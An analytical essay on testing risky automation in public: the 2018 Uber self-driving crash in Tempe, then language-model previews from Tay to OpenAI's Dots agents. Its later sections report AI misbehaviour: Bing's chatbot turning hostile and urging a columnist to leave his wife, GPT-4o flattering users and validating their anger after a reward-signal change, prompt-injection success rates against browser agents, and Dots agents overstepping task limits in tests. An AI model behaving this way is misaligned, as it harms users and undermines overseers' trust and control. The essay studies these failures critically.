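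The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains how Uber's own braking worked. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the pull of gravity, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert that the delay had begun.

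If the hazard was still there after that second, the software braked when it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber said that it had introduced the one-second delay because of false alarms. Software at this stage detects hazards that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for one at 45 mph endangers whoever is behind it. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber's records showed for cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the records do not show how often sudden braking was the cause. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might make technical sense, but objected to combining it with not braking for a crash that the software could not prevent. False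 alarms do not explain this second choice well, because the software had already spent a second checking whether the hazard was real, and hard braking could still have reduced the speed at which the car hit her.

On Mill Avenue, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded as it ended. Vasquez, who had just looked up, turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

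### What harder braking would have changed

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the lost second cost. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that starts at speed $v_0$ and brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ still has a speed $v$ given by

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

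With $a = 7$ and $d = 22$, the impact speed is 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph. An impact at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

Uber's software could not have braked like that, however, because it also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At 5 m/s³ it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than the car had left. If the deceleration grows at a constant rate $j$, then after $t$ seconds the speed and the distance covered are

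$$v = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2 \qquad d = v_0t - \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3$$

For $j = 5$, the car covers the 22 metres in about 1.23 seconds and is still going at about 35 mph. The true speed might have been closer to 30 mph, because the car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn. Both calculations ignore brake lag, the fraction of a second brakes take to respond, so the real impact speeds would have been somewhat higher.

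Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little on its own. The limit on how fast the braking could build up mattered more. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, and the same calculation with that figure gives an impact at about 23 mph. Police tests on that stretch of road showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times gravity, which stops a car doing 43 mph in about 20 metres. Without the limits Uber had set for its software, then, the car could in theory still have stopped short of Herzberg when the software registered the emergency, although a lag of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin.

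Volvo's system would probably have done better, partly because it would have reacted sooner. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle and assuming that the driver did nothing. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 runs the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

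An attentive person would have had more time to react than either system. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view about 243 feet ahead. A driver who braked fully at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching her. This is the best evidence for Uber's approach, because it shows that the second premise was true that night: a supervisor who was watching could have corrected the software's mistake. The case therefore depends on whether the third premise was true and whether Uber had good reason to believe it.

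### One person and a tablet

When Vasquez started at Uber in the summer of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the second person also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. Uber said that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver to do alone, and that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road.

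In Uber's defence, the second person's main job had been to take notes, and the tablet reduced that job to a tap or two. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the work simpler, but thought Uber had given up a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat might spot a hazard, and their presence reminds the driver to keep watching the road. The remaining driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

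Vasquez looked away far more than the tablet required. A camera inside the car recorded her for the whole trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

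The NTSB concluded that Vasquez was looking at her own phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed no activity at the time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' later account, in which she was also looking away from the road, but at a work phone on her knee. They said she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on it while the show played on a phone on the passenger seat.

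The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system because it usually works. She had completed the Tempe loop in autonomous mode 73 times. Researchers have also found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to get worse as the system improves, because people are worse at catching rare failures.

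This undermines the apparent logic of adding a human to an unreliable machine. Let $f$ be the number of dangerous failures per mile and $m$ the chance that the safety driver misses one. The rate of harm is then $fm$. Suppose that engineers cut failures from one in 100 miles to one in 1,000, and that safety drivers, with less to do, go from missing 1% of them to missing 10%. The rate of harm is still one in 10,000 miles, so the test is no safer. A firm that measures only $f$ will not notice this, and may even cut back on supervision because the software has improved, which would raise $m$ further.

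In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person also has to do the parts of the job that the designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, and the shift was due to run until 2:30 in the morning.

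Complacency does not fully explain Vasquez's conduct. A driver's mind may wander after half an hour, but she placed her phone in the console before the car left the garage. Uber banned drivers from using hand-held phones and repeated the ban on posters near the drivers' lounge. She was at fault, and the research on attention does not change that. But the research is relevant to whether Uber could rely on a rule against distraction in a job that makes people prone to it.

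### What Uber knew

Uber had evidence before the crash that its safety drivers were breaking the rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at recordings from the cameras inside the cars, and the company said that they usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017. Because Uber had caught 18 drivers with so little checking, it had good reason to think that there were more.

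Uber was also warned from inside the company. On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the tests, emailed the head of Uber's self-driving unit, its vice president for software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* first reported the email. Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the safety driver behaved poorly or the technology failed. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller also wrote that several safety drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal.

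According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also wrote in the email that cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles and that safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles. He added that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk. He wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

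The NTSB found 37 earlier crashes and incidents from September 2016 to March 2018, or about two a month, while Miller's figure implies about a dozen for February alone. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit Uber's car. In two more, pedestrians vandalized a stationary car. Uber's car struck something only twice, once when it clipped a bent post in a bicycle lane and once when the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

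The two counts differ mainly because the NTSB counted only events in autonomous mode, using records that Uber supplied, while Miller counted damaged cars. He blamed the people at the wheel as well as the technology, so he probably included crashes that happened while a person was driving, and perhaps minor scrapes that were never recorded as crashes. Both counts could therefore be accurate. Miller's is more informative about supervision, because a safety driver who damages cars while driving is a doubtful safeguard against the software's mistakes.

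Even the milder record offered little reassurance about pedestrians. None of the 37 events involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, but by the formula for clean tests, 50,000 laps without such a collision are compatible with a rate of up to about one in 17,000 laps. The fleet had already driven 50,000 laps and was likely to drive many more.

Uber did not dispute Miller's figures in the statement Corbett quotes. It said its team was focused on returning to the road safely, and that an internal review after the crash had covered the information in the email. Five days was a short time to act on the email, so it would be unfair to conclude from the executives' silence that they had decided to ignore Miller. The record on phone use is stronger evidence because it covered almost a year. Uber punished the individuals it caught, but it did not start reviewing the recordings regularly, and midway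 through that year it took the second person out of the car.

Uber also had no procedure requiring it to weigh such evidence. The NTSB found that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated solely to operational safety. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also filled that role. The investigators had to describe the unit's approach to safety using Uber's general list of company norms, which includes "We do the right thing. Period." and, on making bold bets, "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter."

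That attitude is sensible when a company risks its own money. A road test also puts other people at risk, and Herzberg had never agreed to that. Nor could any result count against the norm, since success would vindicate the bet and failure would make the company smarter. To show that learning was its justification, Uber would have needed a more specific criterion, such as a number of phone violations at which it would stop testing with one person per car. The NTSB's account of the company's policies includes no such criterion.

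Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and that only its exact time and place could not have been predicted. He attributed complacency to Uber as well as to Vasquez, and thought the company decided it could do without a second person partly because the tests had been going so well. NASA's managers came to accept damaged O-rings in a similar way. Landsberg was writing with hindsight, which makes most accidents look predictable, but it was possible to know before the crash that the software made no provision for jaywalkers and that safety drivers were using their phones. Nobody at Uber seems to have estimated how often a car would encounter a jaywalker while its driver was looking at a phone. A serious collision of this kind was foreseeable, and the company had most of the information it needed to work out the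 odds, but without that estimate we can't say whether a death was more likely than not at the scale Uber planned.

### Nine months of repairs

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash, and commissioned an outside review of its safety practices. It resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had dealt with nearly every fault that contributed to Herzberg's death:

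- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had settled which system took priority when both tried to brake.
- The one-second suppression was gone, and the software would now brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
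- Two people rode in every car. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before. Uber ran this simulation itself on a case it had studied closely, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar cases would be.

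The speed of these repairs suggests that Uber could have made them earlier, although the change to suppression is the weakest example. Uber reported no rise in false alarms without suppression at 25 mph, but phantom braking is more dangerous at 45. Fixing the radar conflict took real engineering, and doing so before the crash would have meant delaying the tests or running them more slowly in the meantime. Still, Uber would have had something worth testing after the delay, so this remedy was available by the standard suggested earlier. Uber had also planned some of the changes before the crash. This counts in the company's favour, because it was already working on its faults, but it also means that Uber was testing at 45 mph with some faults it had already decided to fix.

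The second person in the car is the clearest case. Uber had put two people in each car until about five months before the crash, so it could have gone back to that without inventing anything. Doing so would have meant paying more in wages and running fewer cars. Reviewing the recordings it already had would have cost even less. A firm that justifies its testing by relying on human supervision should be especially reluctant to cut spending on supervisors, since each cut weakens that justification.

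### Arizona's light supervision

Uber's testing broke no Arizona rules because hardly any applied to it. A 2015 executive order required companies to have a licensed operator who could direct the vehicle if necessary, and proof that they could pay for damage. They did not have to apply for permission or describe their precautions. The order also set up a committee to advise on how best to advance the testing.

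A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies to declare in writing that their cars met certain conditions, including that a car could bring itself to a safe state if its software failed. But this applied only to cars with nobody inside. Uber always had someone in the car, so it did not have to file anything. Arizona had thus adopted Uber's third premise as public policy by treating a person's presence as a safeguard without considering what that person would be doing.

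On March 26, 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. It also noted that Arizona had not changed its requirements by November 2019, which meant that other companies could still test there as Uber had.

Stricter rules proved practical in other states. California had required permits for such tests since 2014. Pennsylvania issued guidance four months after the crash, and its officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced the guidance. A company that wanted to test at more than 25 mph had to put a second person in the car or give a single driver enhanced training. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one, and each had to supply more information before its application was approved.

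The federal government had left the safety of testing largely to the companies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while 62 companies held testing permits in California alone. In *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), his prepared testimony to a Senate committee, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the lack of proper state and federal policy "leaves the public vulnerable to potentially unsafe testing practices". The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plan for preventing crashes and inattentive driving before allowing it to test.

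Uber could fairly say that it had complied with Arizona law, but this was little evidence of safety because the state had never examined the tests. A firm that cites official permission as evidence of safety needs to show that officials examined what they permitted.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. She had crossed illegally, past signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated that she was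 impaired.

Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. At the hearing the prosecutor said that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash "was not a question of if but when".

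*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Vasquez was an hourly worker who had no say in the decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, suppress Uber's or cut the crew to one, and she was the only person prosecutors charged.

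The description only partly fits, because Elish's idea concerns operators with limited control, and Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and nothing in the car prevented braking. The car had not misled her about what it was doing, and she knew the rule on phones. In some forums, Uber was blamed too. The NTSB criticized the company at length, Arizona expelled it, and its self-driving unit had to rebuild much of its organization before it could test again.

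Whether Vasquez deserved blame is a separate question from whether blaming her was enough. A more conscientious driver on that shift might well have saved Herzberg. But Uber had hundreds of safety drivers, had already caught 18 of them on their phones and seldom checked the rest, so replacing one driver would not have made the programme much safer. Both parties were responsible, and neither's share reduces the other's. Vasquez was responsible for what she did on that trip, and Uber for running a test whose safety depended on no safety driver ever doing the same.

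Vasquez pleaded guilty, the family settled, and prosecutors did not charge Uber, so no criminal trial examined the decision to staff the car with one person instead of two.

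## Warning by label: public previews of language models

Uber put a trained employee in the car to catch its software's mistakes. A company that releases a language model as a preview leaves much of that job to its users, who have had no training for it. The label on the product is supposed to tell users that they have this job, but they may not know it.

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and make purchases for its user. In a post that PC Gamer quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, labelled it "cutting edge and experimental", which lowered expectations. He added that he would not use it for high-stakes purposes or with a lot of personal information until the company had studied it "in the wild". This warning disclosed a risk in rough terms and told people how to reduce it. A company spokesperson also told Sherwood News that agent mode was not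 the default and that users were free to choose it. That is true, but it also shifts some of the responsibility for the results onto those users.

Calling a product experimental lowers expectations without disclosing any particular risk. It also shifts responsibility to users, who have learned nothing from the label but can't complain afterwards that nobody warned them. OpenAI was more specific in January 2025 about Operator, its earlier browsing agent. The *Operator System Card* listed the preview's areas of risk as harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections.

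### Tay, Galactica and ChatGPT

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. The company presented it as an experiment in conversation that would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users soon got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the release, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and he blamed a coordinated attack. Microsoft had some reason to be confident, because its similar chatbot XiaoIce had already talked with about 40 million people in China. But XiaoIce had not been used on Twitter, where Microsoft could have expected strangers to try to make a bot repeat abuse. The "experiment" label also did not help the people Tay's posts insulted, most of whom had never used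 the chatbot.

In November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million scientific papers and other texts. Meta bluntly warned visitors that language models make things up, and told them never to follow a model's advice without checking it. On the same website, it promoted Galactica as a tool for summarizing papers and writing encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon shared examples of the model's fluent nonsense and invented references, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it", but many of them had asked for what Meta advertised. The warning was accurate, but anyone who took it seriously had little reason to use Galactica as Meta suggested.

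Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The company wrote in its announcement that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and Altman soon added that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important. ChatGPT had the same fault as Galactica, and OpenAI was about as candid about it as Meta had been. But OpenAI had offered a chatbot to try out, not a scientific reference tool, so the warning conflicted less with the pitch. More than a million people signed up within five days. OpenAI kept the preview open and continued to change the model, but wrong answers remained common.

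### Bing chat and the limits of the laboratory

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI that the companies later identified as an early GPT-4. Microsoft called this a "limited preview" but said in the same announcement that it would expand it to millions of people within weeks. It wanted real-world feedback to improve its models. Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023) encouraged people joining the preview to report bugs. Fortune (2023) wrote of "a strange odor of hastiness" about the launch and Google's competing announcement that week.

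Users soon began posting strange conversations. When one asked for showtimes for a new film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and told him he had not been a good user. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him. On February 14 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with it for two hours. It called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

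Microsoft responded the next day with a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. Users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but the company had found that in chats of 15 or more questions the bot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that did not fit "our designed tone". It thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft wrote that most users would not see this because it took a lot of prompting. On February 17 it limited each chat to five questions.

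Microsoft defended the preview as the only way to find the fault. It wrote that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab", and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover there. This defense assumes that the fault appeared only in long conversations, that Microsoft could not have held them before the release, and that it had no earlier sign of the fault.

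The record casts doubt on all three assumptions. The exchange about the film was much shorter than Roose's two-hour conversation. Microsoft said the trouble began at 15 questions but set its limit at five, which suggests that it did not fully trust that threshold either. A company can also easily arrange long conversations by paying people to talk to a chatbot for an afternoon. Reproducing the variety of the public is harder, because the public includes journalists and pranksters who ask things that no tester would. Microsoft also wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using a search chatbot for entertainment. This is a better argument, because an internal test may well miss a use that nobody at the company has imagined.

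The third assumption is the weakest. In November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney was behaving rudely. In the replies the user posted, the bot wrote that reporting it would be useless because nobody would listen. After the launch, Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that what it learned there had informed the new Bing. The company did not mention those tests in its blog post.

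Those tests used several models over more than two years, so the rude model may not have been the one Microsoft launched. But in 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that Bing had also run a small test with an early version of what became GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot too quickly, because it might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. The hostility was therefore a known kind of fault. One forum complaint does not prove that the executives who approved the launch knew about the hostility, but a company that says it runs tests to learn from them should have a way to get such a complaint to the people who decide.

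Microsoft could have launched with the five-question limit and raised it as it tested longer chats. Instead, it introduced the limit ten days after launch and began raising it within a week. The limit made the chatbot less useful, but the chatbot was still well worth testing.

In Microsoft's favour, the preview had a waiting list, the company described the fault publicly within about a week, and most of the harm was embarrassment, much of it to Microsoft itself. Microsoft (2023) wrote in May that learning from real-world testing had been critical to its success. That may be true, but a preview with shorter chats could have taught it much the same. Users also could not have known from the word "preview" that a search engine might become hostile towards them.

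### GPT-4o: a faulty update with no label

In April 2025 OpenAI released a more consequential fault without warning, in an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had already updated the model several times and expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it prominently.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

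The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

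An invented example shows how a modest change in the mixture can have a large effect. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.9 - 0.3w \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.7 + 0.2w$$

Training favours the candid answer as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Above that, it favours flattery, although the main signal still rewards candour over flattery by as much as before.

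Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked it against safety standards and finally ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

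The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, and training the model partly on such ratings had helped to cause the fault. Learning to please people would raise a model's score on such a test. The automated tests and safety checks did not depend on whether users were pleased, but OpenAI had not designed any of them to track sycophancy. Only the expert testers sensed that something was wrong, and the company gave their doubts less weight than the numbers.

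OpenAI says it had to choose between launching an update that had done well on its metrics and holding it back because of some testers' subjective feelings about it. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

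The sycophancy in this GPT-4o update was not clearly an expected failure. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, so this kind of fault was known. But most of the evidence about the update was favourable, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy that could have revealed the problem. Its worse mistake was having no rule that allowed testers' doubts to stop the release. Some safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. Waiting would also have done little harm, since ChatGPT already had a working model, which OpenAI restored four days later.

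OpenAI published two posts explaining the fault. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that one default personality could not suit everyone, which made the fault sound partly like a matter of taste. Willison (2025) found the first post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good engineering post-mortem after a service outage. The second post is much better because OpenAI admits in it that it overruled a warning.

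Even so, OpenAI argued in the second post that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real-world use helps to reveal problems. That only partly explains this failure, because people inside the company had noticed something before the public complained. The promised changes fit the facts better. OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, add an opt-in test phase for some updates, and publish each update's known limitations. When it released GPT-5 that August, the published results included a test for sycophancy.

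A label would have done little to protect users in April. People can check an answer for invented references, but they will struggle to notice a problem when a chatbot is endorsing their anger or suspicions. It is hard to establish how much harm the update did in those few days, partly because reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions began before it. One such report, a newspaper story about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling", prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's public statements with its actions.

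### Claude for Chrome: a label with a number

Users of Anthropic's browser extension were just as unlikely to notice a prompt injection. But when Anthropic opened its pilot in August 2025, it told them how often its defences failed. The published results showed that the defences helped but left a good deal of risk. Attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time in the main test, although the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types.

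Because Anthropic had published the 11.2% figure, Willison could call it catastrophic, and someone deciding whether to join the pilot could reach the same conclusion. Nobody could have judged the risk this way from the warning "Claude can make mistakes". The figure was still hard to use as a warning, because few people can turn the success rate of attacks into the chance that an ordinary task will go wrong.

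The restrictions on the pilot probably mattered more than the estimate of its risk. Anthropic capped the pilot at 1,000 subscribers and asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. It called them trusted users, though it relied largely on applicants to judge their own suitability. If the risk estimate had been wrong, the cap would have limited the effects to 1,000 accounts and the people who corresponded with them.

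Anthropic also wanted to understand more kinds of attack and get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension widely available. This condition was loose because Anthropic did not name a figure, so almost any improvement could count as much closer. The rates it published later did fall a long way before each expansion of the pilot. Its current safety page reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combines known attack techniques.

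In one version of the extension's side panel, an automated check now approves lower-risk actions by default and stops those that look unsafe, so users have less to supervise. This makes them safer only if the check is more reliable than a person who has already approved dozens of actions that day.

### Dots: known vulnerabilities in an appendix

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working when nobody is talking to them. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to the apps its user chooses, and looks for useful things to do. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) describes an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

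According to Reynar, OpenAI released Dots to individuals on its Pro plan and companies on its Business Premium plan, "with a beta for Enterprise". The cautious label thus went only to large companies, which have lawyers and security departments, and individual subscribers got the same kind of agent without it. Yet OpenAI wrote that it would keep testing Dots and fixing identified problems throughout their deployment, as a company does in a public beta.

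OpenAI published what it knew in a long appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model that runs Dots. Its testers had tried to hijack the agents and extract private data, often by posing as colleagues or online services. Most attempts failed, and the company tightened its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation. OpenAI wrote that it was still addressing "known vulnerabilities" but considered the launch appropriate because exploiting them typically required a lot of preparation, together with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. The testers also often had trouble repeating the attacks.

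The appendix also has figures for several other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 simulated inboxes, each with 500 emails, a third of them attacks | No attack succeeded |
| 2,638 attempts by an automated attacker that kept refining its email | No attack succeeded |
| Difficult workplace tasks, chosen because they were likely to go wrong | Severe misbehaviour in 0.84% |
| Permission or scope changes partway through a task | The dot adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases |
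| Seven tasks in a row, with limits the dot had to infer | Moderate overstepping in 8.6% |
| Twelve tasks in a row, with limits the dot had to infer | Moderate overstepping in 19.7% |

The 16,600 failed attacks on email are good evidence, but not as strong as they may sound. Emails in the same inbox are not independent tests. If each inbox counts as one test, the formula for clean tests still allows that this kind of attack could succeed in up to 3% of inboxes. The automated attacker also missed the weaknesses that human testers found.

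The results for overstepping matter more for an agent that never stops. OpenAI defines overstepping as acts that go beyond the task without severe consequences, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. If the chance is the same for every task, 8.6% over seven tasks is about 1.3% per task. At that rate, a dot would be more likely than not to overstep at least once in 54 tasks, and would have a 72% chance of doing so in 100. The result for twelve tasks is higher than a constant rate would predict, so the risk per task may rise as tasks accumulate. OpenAI built the test around shifting, unstated limits, so ordinary work should go better. It also thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to these acts. Still, some overstepping is close to certain for anyone who uses a dot daily, and OpenAI had good reason to know that before the launch.

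OpenAI has a serious case for launching. The company tested for risks particular to long-running agents, found no severe breaches in the tests of consecutive tasks, and added a second model that reviews some actions before a dot takes them. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that the company launched Dots on an existing model less than a day after postponing a newer one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The postponement is some evidence that OpenAI's launch decisions depend on what it finds.

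The argument about permissive instructions is harder to accept. In late 2025 OpenAI was advising users of its Atlas browser not to give its agent broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. Yet Dots are meant for open-ended goals, and OpenAI describes them as "built to handle everything". If attacks work mainly on users who give an agent a lot of freedom, they work mainly on people who use Dots as OpenAI suggests. The company retested some cases in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission, and found that its new rules had fixed the problems there. But it did not publish how often its human testers had succeeded, or how often they still could. A success rate would help criminals much less than a detailed description of the attacks, and Anthropic had published such a rate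 a year earlier.

Users were also likely to hear a different message first. At the launch, CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quoted Altman comparing a dot to "an AI helper that always has your back". OpenAI promised on its safety page for the launch, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), to keep important decisions in users' hands. Keverenge (2026) noted in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots do ask for approval before sensitive actions. But users who want to know what can still go wrong have to look near the end of a very long technical report.

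### Whether people read the warnings

Researchers have studied security warnings and permission requests much more than words like "preview", and their results do not favour general labels. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the screens on which phone apps used to list what they wanted access to. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list while installing an app, and only 3% of respondents to an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. An app could thus obtain formal consent from nearly all its users, even though very few of them understood what they had agreed to.

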